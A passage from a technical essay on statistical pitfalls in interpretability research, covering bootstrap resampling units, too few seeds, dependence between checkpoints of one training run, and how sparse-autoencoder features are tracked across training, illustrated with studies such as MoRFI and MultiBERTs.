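If seven models are fine-tuned from one base model on different mixtures, sharing a seed would pair the runs only weakly. The seed could give every mixture the same shuffling pattern, but the questions being shuffled would differ.

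Sellam and colleagues test whether an intervention improves on a baseline by using the share of bootstrap replicates with a negative estimated difference as the p-value. These replicates centre on the observed difference, although Hall and Wilson's rule that a bootstrap test must reflect the null hypothesis seems to require centring them on zero. Both approaches give the same p-value if the bootstrap errors are symmetric.

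Sellam and colleagues prove that, as the numbers of runs and examples grow in a fixed proportion, the error of the estimated average and the error in the bootstrap replicates approach the same normal distribution. The proof is difficult because two measurements can share a run or an example, so the measurements are not independent. They show that the error splits into one part from the runs, one from the examples, and a remainder that becomes negligible.

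The theorem requires independent runs, independent examples, and a metric that is an average over examples. The squared metric must also have a finite expected value overall, within each run, and for almost every example. A feature's mean activation should meet the conditions on the metric, but MoRFI's selection rule does not, because the trend tests and the top-K cut-off turn averages into yes-or-no decisions. Sellam and colleagues expect the method to work for some other metrics, provided they behave like averages in large samples.

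The theorem also doesn't give a minimum number of runs, and bootstrapping only a few can be badly misleading. With three runs, the bootstrap understates the standard error due to variation between runs by 18 per cent, compared with 2 per cent for 25 runs. The p-values can be much further off. If an intervention helps in all three paired runs, resampling the runs gives a p-value of zero, even though all three would improve one time in eight if the intervention had no effect and each run were equally likely to improve or get worse.

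### Twenty-five runs and sixty occupations

Sellam and colleagues tried the method on gender bias. They trained a small classifier on top of each BERT model to predict which person a pronoun refers to, and tested it on sentences about 60 occupations. They measured bias as the correlation between the classifier's preference for male or female pronouns for each occupation and the occupation's actual share of men and women.

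The intervention, further training on text with randomly swapped pronouns, reduced the average bias correlation from 0.423 to 0.261 in the paired comparison (p = 0.001). Before the intervention, individual models ranged from about 0.1 to 0.7, so an estimate of BERT's bias from a single model could have fallen anywhere in that range.

They then trained 25 new models from scratch to test whether it would be better to use the altered text from the beginning. Because these were new models, the comparison is unpaired. The new models had a slightly lower bias correlation, but the strength of the evidence depended heavily on what was resampled.

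| Resampled | Estimated difference | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs only | −0.070 | 0.005 |
| Occupations only | −0.067 | 0.053 |
| Both | −0.064 | 0.132 |

Resampling only the runs would have shown a clear improvement, which might be true for these 60 occupations but is much less certain for others. If the errors are roughly normal, the first two p-values imply standard errors of about 0.027 from runs and 0.041 from occupations. Combined, they give a standard error of about 0.050, close to the 0.057 implied by the joint result.

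The choice of occupations was the larger source of uncertainty here, because there were only 60 occupations and 25 runs on each side. In a study with 10,461 questions and one training run per mixture, resampling only the questions probably leaves out most of the uncertainty, because it doesn't capture variation between training runs.

### Tokens, questions and templates

Prompts raise a similar problem on a smaller scale. Tokens from the same prompt tend to have similar activations, so twenty tokens from one prompt carry less information than twenty tokens from twenty prompts. If two tokens in a prompt have a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of a mean over prompts of $m$ tokens is larger than for independent tokens by a factor of

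$$1 + (m-1)\rho.$$

With 20 tokens per prompt and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the variance of the mean is 6.7 times what it would be if the tokens were independent, so a bootstrap that resamples single tokens would understate the standard error by a factor of 2.6. Cluster resampling avoids this by drawing whole prompts with all their tokens. MoRFI does this automatically because it averages over each prompt's tokens before resampling.

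It doesn't do the same for questions. The questions come from only 12 templates, one for each type of fact, such as "Where was X born?" or "What is the capital of X?" Questions from the same template share most of their words and ask for the same kind of answer, so probably many features will react to them similarly.

Which unit to resample depends on the claim. If the claim is about other questions from the same 12 templates, the bootstrap should resample questions, preferably within each template so that the proportions stay the same. If it is about factual questions in general, the 12 templates are themselves a small sample, and the bootstrap should resample whole templates. Suppose the activations of two questions from the same template have a correlation of 0.05. With about 870 questions per template, the standard error of a feature's mean would be 6.5 per cent of $\sigma_i$ instead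 of 1 per cent, as if there were 235 independent questions. Some of this error cancels when models are compared on the same questions, but not if training changes a feature more on some templates than on others.

MoRFI's requirement that a feature pass in every replicate would work badly if whole templates were resampled. A feature that fires on only one of the 12 templates would be absent from 35 per cent of replicates. A feature that fires on five would have only a 21 per cent chance of being present in all 1,000 replicates, and one that fires on six would have a 78 per cent chance. The test would need a lower threshold or a separate trajectory for each template. Twelve rising trajectories would show that a trend is broad, but they would not be independent confirmations, since one run effect could push up all of them.

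### When can features be resampled?

Resampling features makes sense for claims about groups of features. For example, a researcher might want to know whether features related to places rise more often than others, and treat the SAE's features as a sample of those that another SAE might have learned. Resampling features can't show whether an individual feature, such as feature 10,007, has a real trend, because a replicate that includes the feature three times only repeats the same trajectory.

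The main danger is treating related features as independent. If 1,000 features form 100 groups of ten near-copies, they carry about as much information as 100 features, and resampling individual features gives a confidence interval that is too narrow by a factor of about three. Resampling whole groups corrects this.

Piotr Jedryszek and Oliver Crook chose their resampling units carefully in *Towards Efficient Auto-Interpretability of Boltz-1 Sparse Autoencoders* (2026). Boltz-1 is an open model that predicts protein structure, and its SAE features fire on residues, the individual amino acids in a protein chain. They wanted to find interpretable features efficiently, and tested whether it helps to look for features that reappear when the SAE is retrained with another seed.

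| Claim | Unit resampled | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| One feature prefers a histidine in a particular motif | Proteins | 114 times the usual rate | 68 to 178 |
| Reproducible features match known biological concepts more often | Whole layers of the model | 1.97 times as often | 1.72 to 2.24 |
| The best-matching features are also the more reproducible ones | Concepts, each with all its layers | Correlation of 0.51 | 0.39 to 0.59 |
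| Screening for reproducible features saves evaluations | Features | 4.4 times fewer | 2.2 to 8.5 |

For the first claim, Jedryszek and Crook resampled proteins because residues within a protein are not independent. The second claim covers 4,881 features from 21 layers, and features in the same layer may be similar. The third uses the best feature for each of 35 concepts in each of 21 layers, or 735 features. If those 735 features were independent, the interval for the correlation would be about 0.45 to 0.56, roughly half as wide as the one Jedryszek and Crook report. Only the last claim relies on resampling single features, and those came from one layer.

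Layers are not fully independent either, because each one builds on the output of the one before. All the layers also belong to a single trained copy of Boltz-1, so none of these intervals accounts for how the results might change if someone trained the model again. A study of checkpoints from one training run has the same limitation. If a chance event in that run raised thousands of features together, resampling features would make the average rise look very precise. MoRFI's data come from one layer per model, so a researcher couldn't resample layers but could resample groups of features whose activations on the questions are strongly correlated.

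### One training run as one data point

If each condition has several runs, a simpler alternative to the Multi-Bootstrap is to reduce each run to a single number and apply a permutation test to those numbers.

Zachary Baker and Yuxiao Li do this in *Analysis of Variational Sparse Autoencoders* (2025). A variational SAE adds random noise to its activations during training, which might lead to more general features. They compared different versions of this design with standard SAEs and trained most versions 13 times, changing only the seed. All the SAEs were trained on the same small language model, so the results concern ways of training an SAE, not ways of training a language model.

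To compare two versions, the researchers shuffle the 26 results four million times. In one comparison, the two versions explained 82.8 and 84.6 per cent of the variance in the language model's activations. Results for the same version typically varied by about 0.1 percentage points between seeds, and no shuffle produced a difference as large as the 1.8 points between the versions. After the researchers matched five details of the implementation, the remaining difference was 0.03 points, with a p-value of 0.39. They describe this as a failure to detect a difference, not proof that the versions are equivalent.

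The smallest possible two-sided p-value for $n$ runs per arm (the runs of one condition) is

$$\frac{2}{\binom{2n}{n}},$$

where the denominator is the number of ways to divide $2n$ runs into two equal groups. Two of these divisions separate the runs completely, one in each direction.

| Runs per arm | Possible divisions | Smallest two-sided p-value | Features separated by chance, out of 32,768 |
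|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 0.1 | 3,277 |
| 5 | 252 | 0.008 | 260 |
| 10 | 184,756 | 0.00001 | 0.4 |
| 13 | 10,400,600 | 0.0000002 | 0.006 |

Baker and Li chose 13 runs per arm because it is the smallest number that can meet the very strict five-standard-deviation threshold for significance. Twelve runs per arm would be enough for a Bonferroni correction over 32,768 features.

Experiments often use three runs per arm, which is too few for a test based only on the order of the results to reach even the usual threshold of 0.05. *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (2025) compares two training methods with three seeds each. The worst run of the new method beat the best run of the old one on all four metrics, by 0.0436 on the main measure of correct programs. No ordering of six runs could be clearer, yet the two-sided p-value is 0.1. The size of the gap makes a real difference more plausible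 than it would be from the order alone, but using the size requires assumptions about how results vary between seeds. Such assumptions may be reasonable for a single planned comparison, but in a search through 32,768 features, about 3,277 would show complete separation by chance.

Spreading runs over ordered conditions uses them more efficiently than splitting them into two arms. With fourteen models, the smallest possible p-value is 0.0006 for two arms of seven and 0.000000003 for two models at each of seven mixtures. However, the ordered design works best for features that rise or fall steadily, while two arms at the extremes can also detect a feature that changes suddenly.

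### Does averaging over training lengths count as replication?

MoRFI averages each mixture's activations over six training lengths. This does protect against a fluctuation that appears at one checkpoint and is gone at the next. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports an example from one of its experiments. A short early phase of training on artificial data seemed to improve a model's score on a grammar test by 2.93 points at the last checkpoint compared. Averaged over six checkpoints, the effect was −0.28 points, and only two of the six favoured the extra phase.

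The average shrinks run effects by an amount that depends partly on the seeds, which Dimakopoulos and colleagues don't report. They also appear to have drawn the training questions only once for each mixture and used the same set at every length. If the set for the 75 per cent mixture happened to contain unusually many questions about music, all six of its models would show the effect.

Suppose a run effect of 5 per cent of $\sigma_i$ combines two independent parts, 3 per cent from the choice of training questions and 4 per cent from the seed. If every model had its own seed, averaging over six lengths would leave

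$$\sqrt{3^2 + \frac{4^2}{6}} \approx 3.4 \text{ per cent}.$$

Six complete replications would reduce the figure to 2.0 per cent. If the models for each mixture also shared a seed, it could stay close to 5 per cent. Averaging over lengths therefore provides anywhere from almost no replication to a modest amount.

Sellam and colleagues had a similar structure, with five classifiers trained on top of each BERT model. They averaged over the five classifiers and resampled only the BERT models. Applying this rule to MoRFI would mean averaging over the training lengths and resampling the independently drawn training sets. Each mixture has only one such set, so every replicate would contain the same seven sets, and the bootstrap would show no variation between runs.

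The team could have trained three independent replicates per mixture with about the same compute. Training separate models for 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 epochs takes 150 epochs per mixture. A single 50-epoch run, saved every 10 epochs, covers the same lengths in 50 epochs, and because the learning rate is constant, its intermediate models are not at a disadvantage. Each replicate could have had its own seed and, as far as the supply of unknown facts allowed, its own training questions.

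### Where can researchers find repeated runs?

Few research groups can afford to pretrain a language model many times, so most rely on published collections of training runs. PolyPythias (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025), which extends an earlier collection called Pythia, is probably the most useful for studying checkpoints. It has ten runs at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with 154 checkpoints per run. The runs at each size are meant to differ only in their initial weights and the order and grouping of their training text. EleutherAI, the organisation behind Pythia, has also published the data orders.

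Van der Wal and colleagues found that the runs mostly learned at a similar pace, but by the end of training, agreement between their answers to individual questions was only about halfway between chance and perfect. Two of the ten largest models were outliers, with sudden spikes in their training loss. Ten runs are enough to notice such outliers but too few to estimate how common they are. A bootstrap over the ten would leave out both outliers in about 11 per cent of replicates and include one or both several times in many others.

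*Pythia*, an independent note on the released files, later reported that the original runs at the two smallest sizes used a version of the training text without duplicates, while the nine additional runs used the standard version. EleutherAI's pages for these two sizes now hold models trained on the standard text. Anyone using older copies should leave out the original run, because it differs from the others in training text as well as seed.

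PolyPythias doesn't vary the data mixture. *DataDecide* (2025) does, with 25 data recipes, 14 model sizes and three seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. Only the largest models, with about a billion parameters, have three complete runs. At smaller sizes, the second and third runs stop after a quarter of the planned computation. On most tasks, the standard deviation in accuracy between seeds was as high as 2 percentage points for some recipes. Three runs per recipe are too few to compare two recipes feature by feature, but five recipes with a natural order, such as increasingly strict filtering, would allow 168 million arrangements of their 15 runs.

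| Collection | Runs per setting | Checkpoints during training | Data varied |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiBERTs | 25 | 28 each for five runs | no |
| PolyPythias | 10 | 154 per run | no |
| *DataDecide* | 3, complete only at the largest size | yes | 25 recipes |

More recent releases add detail but few repeated training runs. Nezhurina, Franke and colleagues (2025) published *OPEN-SCI-REF 0.01*, a family of models trained on eight datasets, along with all the intermediate checkpoints, but did not mention repeated seeds in their announcement. In 2026 the user teys7007 released one more run of the 160-million-parameter Pythia model, with closely spaced checkpoints early in training, where the original checkpoints are too far apart to follow some rapid changes.

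Researchers use these collections in different ways. *Start Making Sense(s)* (2025) bases its main analysis of attention on the original Pythia runs and uses the extra seeds to check robustness. *Language Model Behavioral Phases are Consistent Across Architecture, Training Data, and Scale* (2025) combines Pythia with repeated runs of GPT-2, leaving out a seed with a known fault. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (2026) follows all ten of the largest PolyPythias models over 40 checkpoints, but compares the 25 *DataDecide* recipes using one seed each. Its PolyPythias results can therefore support claims about a training procedure, but a difference between two recipes could still be due to the particular runs compared.

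Pretraining runs are also harder to use for studying SAE features, because models that start from different initial weights may not represent the same things along the same directions. A researcher therefore can't simply apply one SAE to all ten. Fine-tuned copies of a single base model are much easier to compare and take far less compute to produce. For a study like MoRFI, a few more fine-tuning runs per mixture would probably be more useful than any of the existing collections.

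## Are checkpoints from one training run independent?

Saving another checkpoint takes far less compute than doing another training run, so a study of training length often has many checkpoints but only one run. These checkpoints are not independent, because each is the previous model plus some further updates. In a run of 50 epochs, the model at epoch 40 has already had four-fifths of the updates that produce the final model. If chance raises a feature's value in the first ten epochs, the value stays high at every later checkpoint unless later updates lower it.

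Shuffling the checkpoints discards this history. A permutation test assumes every order of the values is equally likely, including orders that jump up and down between neighbours. Training rarely produces such jagged series, even when it has no systematic effect on a feature. The test therefore compares a smooth series with jagged ones, which makes the p-value too small.

### Six points on a random walk

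A random walk is the simplest model of a feature that drifts with no tendency to rise or fall. Its value at each checkpoint is the previous value plus an independent random step, equally likely to be positive or negative. Six checkpoints have five steps between them, so the probability that the feature rises every time is $(1/2)^5$, or 1 in 32. If the six values were exchangeable, all 720 orderings would be equally likely, and the probability would be 1 in 720.

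Along the training-length axis, MoRFI also accepts trajectories in which one of the 15 pairs falls. This requires a single downward step that is smaller than the upward steps next to it. If the steps are typically of similar size, a downward step at either end has a one-in-two chance of being smaller than its only neighbour. A step in one of the three middle positions has a one-in-three chance of being the smallest of three. Each pattern of signs has probability 1/32, so the total is

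$$\frac{1}{32}\left(1 + 2\times\frac12 + 3\times\frac13\right) = \frac{3}{32}.$$

| | Exchangeable values | Random walk |
|---|---|---|
| Rises at every step | 1 in 720 | 1 in 32 |
| Passes MoRFI's test for a rise | 1 in 120 | 3 in 32 |
| Expected passes among 32,768 features | 273 | 3,072 |

Averaging over the seven mixtures, as MoRFI does, wouldn't change the right-hand column. The average of seven independent random walks is another random walk with smaller steps, and step size doesn't affect how often every step goes up.

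For MoRFI, the left-hand column is probably the better guide if every model had its own seed, and the right-hand column if the models for each mixture shared one. Dimakopoulos and colleagues don't report the seeds. The early-stopped models do belong first in the order, since accuracy peaked before epoch 10 in every case.

Under the random-walk null hypothesis, an increase at every step across six checkpoints has a two-sided p-value of 1/16, or about 0.06. So no feature in a single run of six checkpoints could reach the usual 0.05 threshold from the order of its values alone. To pass a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 features, a feature would have to rise across 22 checkpoints in a row, compared with ten if the values were exchangeable.

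### Spurious trends in economics and hydrology

Economists ran into this problem in series such as prices and consumption, which change little from one period to the next. In *Spurious Regressions in Econometrics*, Granger and Newbold (1974) generated 100 pairs of unrelated random walks, each 50 steps long. Using a standard regression test at the 5 per cent level, they found a significant relationship in about three-quarters of the pairs. To keep the error rate at 5 per cent, they would have needed a threshold of 11.2 for the test statistic instead of about 2.

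A feature plotted against training length is closer to the case that Phillips and Durlauf analysed in *Trends versus Random Walks in Time Series Analysis* (1988), where a researcher fits a time trend to a series that has none. More checkpoints make a false trend more likely. Kendall's $\tau$ has a standard deviation of 0.05 for 154 exchangeable values, but about 0.49 for a random walk of the same length. The Mann-Kendall test uses the smaller figure, so it would detect a trend in more than four-fifths of features that follow a random walk.

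Granger and Newbold recommend analysing the changes from one period to the next instead of the levels. In their simulations, this reduced the false positive rate for a pair of random walks from 76 to 8 per cent, though they warn that it is not a universal solution. Six checkpoints give only five changes, and even if all five are rises, the p-value is again 1/16.

Hydrologists use the Mann-Kendall test on records such as river flow, where a wet year often follows another wet year. Hamed and Rao (1998), in *A modified Mann-Kendall trend test for autocorrelated data*, corrected it for autocorrelation, the correlation of a series with a delayed copy of itself. Positive autocorrelation makes the statistic $S$ vary more than the standard formula assumes. Their correction multiplies the variance of $S$ by

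$$\frac{n}{n^*} = 1 + \frac{2}{n(n-1)(n-2)}\sum_{k}(n-k)(n-k-1)(n-k-2)\,r_k,$$

where $r_k$ is the autocorrelation of the ranks at a delay of $k$ steps, and $n^*$ is the effective sample size. If 50 observations have an autocorrelation of 0.5 between neighbours and none at longer delays, the variance nearly doubles, and the series is worth about 26 independent observations.

The autocorrelations have to be estimated from the same short series. The R function *mmkh*, which implements the correction, removes the estimated trend and then uses only the statistically significant autocorrelations. With six values, an autocorrelation has to exceed about 0.80 to be significant at the 5 per cent level, but the usual formula can't give a positive autocorrelation above 0.71. The correction can therefore never make the test stricter for six checkpoints, however strongly they depend on each other.

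### Why six or seven checkpoints are too few for a block bootstrap

The ordinary bootstrap draws single observations, which would destroy the links between neighbouring checkpoints. A block bootstrap draws stretches of consecutive observations and joins them together:

1. Choose a block length, long enough that observations further apart than this are nearly independent.
2. List every stretch of that length in the series.
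3. Draw stretches with replacement and join them until the new series is as long as the original.
4. Compute the trend statistic, and repeat.

The new series keep the short-range dependence but lose any overall trend, so computing the statistic on them shows how large it gets by chance. The R package *modifiedmk*, a collection of adjusted trend tests, offers this method alongside variance corrections and prewhitening, which subtracts from each value the part that the previous value predicts.

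Six checkpoints contain only four blocks of three: 1–3, 2–4, 3–5 and 4–6. Drawing two blocks with replacement gives 16 possible series. If the feature rose at every step, only the first block followed by the last reproduces the full rise, so the smallest possible one-sided p-value is 1/16. Blocks of two give 125 series but preserve only the dependence between adjacent checkpoints. Longer blocks preserve more of the dependence but give fewer possible series, and a seventh checkpoint barely helps. If the feature follows a random walk, no block length is sufficient, because the effect of a step never fades.

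### Does training drift like a random walk?

The evidence suggests that a model's weights wander during training, but less freely than a random walk. *Representational drift in a code model* (Wilam, 2026) reports the most detailed recent measurements, from one pretraining run of OpenCoder-1.5B, an open model for writing code. The run used two trillion tokens at a constant learning rate.

Wilam assumes a type of optimiser that moves a weight by roughly the learning rate $\eta$ at each step. If successive steps were independent, $D$ steps would move it by about $\eta\sqrt{D}$. Over 20,000 to 30,000 steps, the weights in the one layer Wilam measured moved 0.65 times that far early in training and 0.30 times late in training. Successive steps partly cancel, so Wilam describes the movement as a walk confined to a shrinking region.

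What the neurons responded to also kept changing. Wilam followed 169 Python language elements, such as the keyword "for", and recorded the 5 per cent of neurons that responded most strongly to each. All 169 sets were still changing at the end of training, although the model's performance on the elements Wilam could test had levelled off after 4 per cent of training. For 167 elements, the set at any checkpoint was most similar to the set at a neighbouring checkpoint, which is the kind of dependence that shuffling ignores. Neurons that left a set rejoined it at about three times the rate at which comparable neurons outside it joined, so the drift partly reverses.

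Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, also found that the weights moved more slowly than in a random walk. Quadrupling the number of steps doubles the typical distance a random walk covers, but late in pretraining it multiplied the distance by only about 1.6 to 1.8. These long stretches of pretraining changed the model's predictions on ordinary prose no more than random weight changes of the same size would. Supervised fine-tuning, the kind of training MoRFI studies, changed those predictions about five times as much as random changes of the same size. A random walk may therefore describe the accidental part of fine-tuning, but fine-tuning as a whole clearly has a direction.

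Earlier work found a similar mixture. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein (2018), in *PCA of high dimensional random walks with comparison to neural network training*, compared the training of an image classifier to a random walk with a constant push in one direction. *Anomalous diffusion dynamics of learning in deep neural networks* (2020) reports that training first moves faster than a random walk and later slower. Unbroken rises are more common than 1 in 32 in the faster phase, when successive steps tend to go in the same direction, and rarer in the slower phase, when steps partly cancel. So for a feature late in a long run, the chance of an unbroken rise over six checkpoints is probably between 1 in 720 and 1 in 32, though nobody seems to have measured it for SAE features.

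Theory also gives a reason to expect drift after a model has stopped improving. *Stochastic Gradient Descent-Induced Drift of Representation in a Two-Layer Neural Network* (Pashakhanloo and Koulakov, 2023) showed that, in a simple two-layer network, the randomness of training moves the weights along directions that leave performance unchanged. The theory predicts slower drift for inputs that the network sees more often. Wilam tested for this pattern and didn't find it, so the theory doesn't fully explain drift in a language model.

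How far a model's weights move between checkpoints depends heavily on the learning rate. *Large Diffusion Models Need More Than EMA* (2026) found that, late in training, an image generator's weights moved about 68 units per 1,000 steps at a constant learning rate and less than 1 when the rate had decayed towards zero. Dimakopoulos and colleagues used a constant learning rate for up to 50 epochs, so their models' weights probably kept moving well after accuracy on the development questions had peaked.

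### Training length or data mixture as the axis?

The models trained on the seven mixtures avoid much of this problem because each comes from a separate run. The model trained on 50 per cent unknown facts does not start from the one trained on 25 per cent, so chance effects in one run cannot carry over to the other. Shuffling the mixture labels is therefore much easier to justify than shuffling training lengths, as long as the training sets do not overlap in a way that links neighbouring mixtures.

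Dimakopoulos and colleagues prefer the mixture axis for a different reason. Longer training can cause overfitting, and it can also shift the model's activations towards the style and content of the training data, whether or not the facts are new. Mixtures of equal size, trained for the same number of epochs, differ mainly in their share of unknown facts.

The team takes the overlap between the two axes as a sign of a shared signal, and this overlap extends beyond Llama's four features. Across the three base models, 15 features appear in both axes' tables of the most effective features.

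| Base model | On both axes | Same direction | Opposite directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 5 | 3 | 2 |
| Mistral 7B v0.3 | 6 | 3 | 3 |

Only six of the 15 trend in the same direction on both axes, slightly fewer than the 7.5 expected by chance. The steering test probably accounts for some of the overlap, because the team ranked both sets of candidates by how much they improved the same model on the same questions. A feature that strongly affects the answers would rank highly on both axes if it passed both trend filters, whatever the reason for its trends.

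### One slope per run

Training length is still the natural axis for questions about when a feature appears or how quickly it changes. The simplest way to deal with dependent checkpoints is to reduce each run to one number. For run $r$, with feature values $x_r(t)$ at training lengths $t$, the slope of the best-fitting line is

$$b_r = \frac{\sum_t (t-\bar t)\,x_r(t)}{\sum_t (t-\bar t)^2}.$$

The researcher then tests whether the average slope across independent runs is zero. Serial dependence makes slopes vary more from run to run, but this test measures that variation directly, so the researcher doesn't have to model how checkpoints depend on each other.

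Suppose five runs have slopes of 0.021, 0.034, −0.008, 0.027 and 0.016 per ten epochs. Their mean is 0.018 with a standard error of 0.007, and a two-sided t-test gives a p-value of about 0.07. Any of the four positive runs could have looked convincing alone, especially with closely spaced checkpoints.

A test that uses only the signs of the slopes needs at least six runs, all with the same sign, to reach a p-value below 0.05, and at least 21 to pass a Bonferroni correction for 32,768 features. With the ten runs of PolyPythias, it could give a p-value as low as 0.002. MoRFI's data already contain seven slopes against training length for each feature, one per mixture. If the runs for different mixtures were independent and training length had no effect, about 512 of the 32,768 features would have seven slopes with the same sign by chance.

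Measuring the noise between neighbouring checkpoints can't replace comparing runs with different seeds. Two checkpoints a few steps apart have been affected by nearly all the same random events in training, so they can agree closely even when another seed would give a very different value. *Signal and Noise* (2025), a paper on evaluating language models, defines checkpoint noise and variation between seeds as separate quantities, and averages the last few checkpoints of each run before measuring the variation between seeds.

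### Subtracting a control run

Even a slope that is consistent across runs shows only that longer training changes the feature. To test whether the unknown facts in the training data cause the change, researchers need a control run with the same base model, schedule and length but neutral data. They can then look for a trend in the difference between the two runs.

MoRFI's models trained only on known facts could serve as controls at every training length. Here is an invented example for one feature.

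| Training data | Early stop | 10 epochs | 20 | 30 | 40 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only unknown facts | 0.21 | 0.24 | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.35 | 0.38 |
| Only known facts | 0.21 | 0.23 | 0.27 | 0.29 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Difference | 0.00 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.02 | 0.03 |

The feature rises by 0.17 when the fine-tuning data includes unknown facts and by 0.14 when it doesn't. Most of the rise is therefore a general effect of fine-tuning on short questions and answers, and only 0.03 could be due to unknown facts.

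Subtracting a control run from a treated run doesn't remove serial dependence. The difference between two independent random walks is itself a random walk, with steps about 1.4 times as large, so it still rises at every step across six checkpoints with probability 1 in 32. Researchers need several pairs of treated and control runs, and should fit one slope to the difference in each pair.

*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* uses another kind of control, which repeats the same training with only the seed changed. The paper describes the resulting spread as what happens when the experimenter does nothing. A study of training length needs both these repeats, which measure accidental differences between runs, and a run on neutral data, which measures the effect that any training of that length would have.

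### Drift that all features share

A change in the overall scale of the model's activations can move thousands of features together. Wilam found that raw responses to 148 of the 169 Python elements shrank during training. But when Wilam measured responses relative to each neuron's usual spread, responses to 144 of the elements grew. The direction of a trend can therefore depend on the choice of scale.

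One way to separate shared drift from a feature's own drift is to divide each feature's change by its typical variation between prompts, then subtract the median scaled change across all active features. If features drifted independently, increases and decreases would largely cancel and the median would stay near zero, so a clear shift in the median suggests a common cause. But if the training data changed most features in the same direction, subtracting the median also removes a real effect. A control run without the unknown facts shows how much of the shared drift occurs anyway.

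Principal component analysis, which finds the patterns that account for most of the variation, is less reliable for detecting shared drift. Antognini and Sohl-Dickstein proved that a single component explains about 60 per cent of the variance in a long random walk with many dimensions. That component follows half a cosine wave, so it only rises or only falls. For six checkpoints, their approach gives 64 per cent. Tens of thousands of features that wandered independently would therefore appear to share one dominant, steady trend.

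## Is it the same feature at every checkpoint?

The tests so far assume that all the means in a trajectory measure the same thing. But a feature depends on both the model and the SAE, and training changes the activations the SAE receives. A trajectory can therefore rise or fall because the SAE fits some checkpoints better than others. Researchers follow features across checkpoints in three main ways, each with its own source of false trends.

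| Method | What forms the trajectory | How a false trend can arise |
|---|---|---|
| One SAE for all checkpoints | The feature's mean activation | The SAE fits some checkpoints less well |
| A new SAE for each checkpoint | A chain of matched features | Matches fail, so features seem to appear or vanish |
| One crosscoder for all checkpoints | The length of the feature's direction | The sparsity penalty shrinks or splits features |

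### One SAE for every checkpoint

MoRFI applies one published SAE to all its checkpoints. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (2026) uses the same approach with much smaller SAEs of 256 features, trained only on the base model's activations. Reusing an SAE across checkpoints removes the need to match features, but the model's own directions may move away from the SAE's fixed ones.

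Suppose a concept adds 10 units along a feature's encoder direction, and the feature subtracts a threshold of 4, so its activation is 6. If training rotates the concept's direction by an angle $\theta$ without changing its strength, the activation becomes $10\cos\theta - 4$.

| Rotation | 0° | 20° | 40° | 60° |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation | 6.0 | 5.4 | 3.7 | 1.0 |

If a concept's direction rotates gradually across the seven mixtures, its SAE feature would pass MoRFI's test for a falling trend, even though the model represents the concept as strongly as before. False rises are also possible. If fine-tuning adds something the SAE has no feature for, the features with the closest directions may respond to it.

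A simple check is to measure the SAE's reconstruction error at every checkpoint. If the error grows steadily with the share of unknown facts, some of the trends may come from the worsening fit.

### A new SAE for every checkpoint

A freshly trained SAE can adapt to such rotations, but its features come in no fixed order, so researchers have to match them across checkpoints. In *Tracking the Feature Dynamics in LLM Training*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2024) proposed SAE-Track, a compromise in which each SAE starts from the weights of the previous one. This makes features easier to follow, but it might preserve some that a fresh SAE would not find.

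In *Features have life history. And we should care*, Stecher and colleagues instead trained independent SAEs on two Pythia models, with 160 and 410 million parameters. They trained one SAE for each of four layers per model at steps 0, 1,000, 10,000, 40,000, 80,000, 120,000 and 143,000, for a total of 56.

They recorded each feature's activations on the same 20,000 tokens and counted a feature as alive if it fired on at least 0.5 per cent of them. For each pair of neighbouring checkpoints, an algorithm matched features one to one to maximise the total correlation between their activations. They kept only matches with a correlation of at least 0.5. They counted a live feature as a birth if it had no match at the previous checkpoint, and as a death if it had none at the next.

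This standard is fairly loose, because at a correlation of 0.5 one feature accounts for only a quarter of the variance in the other. Similarity can also decrease along a chain of matches. If feature B has a correlation of 0.5 with both A and C, the correlation between A and C could be anywhere from −0.5 to 1. If both correlations with B exceed about 0.71, the correlation between A and C must be positive.

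Stecher and colleagues report that features emerge, disappear and reorganise about 40 times faster in the first 1 per cent of training than afterwards. The uneven spacing of the checkpoints could explain part of this difference. The first gap is 1,000 steps long, while the other five average 28,400. If no feature really changed but matching failed equally often in every gap, features would still seem to emerge 28 times as often per step in the first gap.

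But the raw counts suggest that the early burst is real. They are in thousands, and each birth counts once for every token on which the new feature fires.

| Training steps | Births, 160M model | Births, 410M model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1,000 | 1,288 | 1,414 |
| 1,000 to 10,000 | 154 | 287 |
| 10,000 to 143,000 (four gaps) | 91 | 82 |

Births fell by a factor of eight in one model and five in the other from the first gap to the second, although the second gap is nine times as long. A burst at the start is also expected, because the model has random weights at step 0.

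The team then looked for features that stayed matched through at least four of the six checkpoints after step 0. They found 51 of these "persistent carriers" in the smaller model and 49 in the larger. To test their importance, the team removed them all at once and measured how much the model's prediction loss increased. They did the same for two comparison groups of about the same size, taken from a hierarchy in which a broad feature ranks above narrower ones that fire on a subset of its tokens. The brackets show 95 per cent intervals.

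| Features removed | Added loss, 160M | Added loss, 410M |
|---|---|---|
| Persistent carriers | 0.90 (0.51 to 1.26) | 0.52 (0.48 to 0.56) |
| Less persistent, same level of the hierarchy | 0.57 (0.27 to 0.90) | 0.14 (0.12 to 0.17) |
| Bottom of the hierarchy | −0.01 (−0.17 to 0.12) | 0.24 (0.23 to 0.26) |

Removing the carriers did the most damage in both models. The paper's claimed 91-fold gap between the carriers and the bottom group is much less informative, because it divides by an effect indistinguishable from zero. In the larger model the gap is about twofold. In the smaller model, removing the 19 carriers that the team could not label confidently added 0.91 to the loss, while removing the other 32 added 0.001. Many of the 19 respond to fragments of characters.

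The intervals come from 1,000 bootstrap resamples of only 32 chunks of text. Every replicate removes the same features from the same model, so the intervals leave out variation from retraining the model or the SAEs, and from the matching that decided which features count as persistent. They also can't account for kinds of text missing from the 32 chunks, and a kind that makes up 2 per cent of the data would be missing about half the time. For the 19 hard-to-label carriers, the interval runs from 0.06 to 2.55, which suggests that a few chunks dominate the estimate.

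The intervals for carriers and less persistent features overlap in the smaller model. Since the team measured both groups on the same text, bootstrapping the difference between them would better test whether persistence matters.

### The bias of studying survivors

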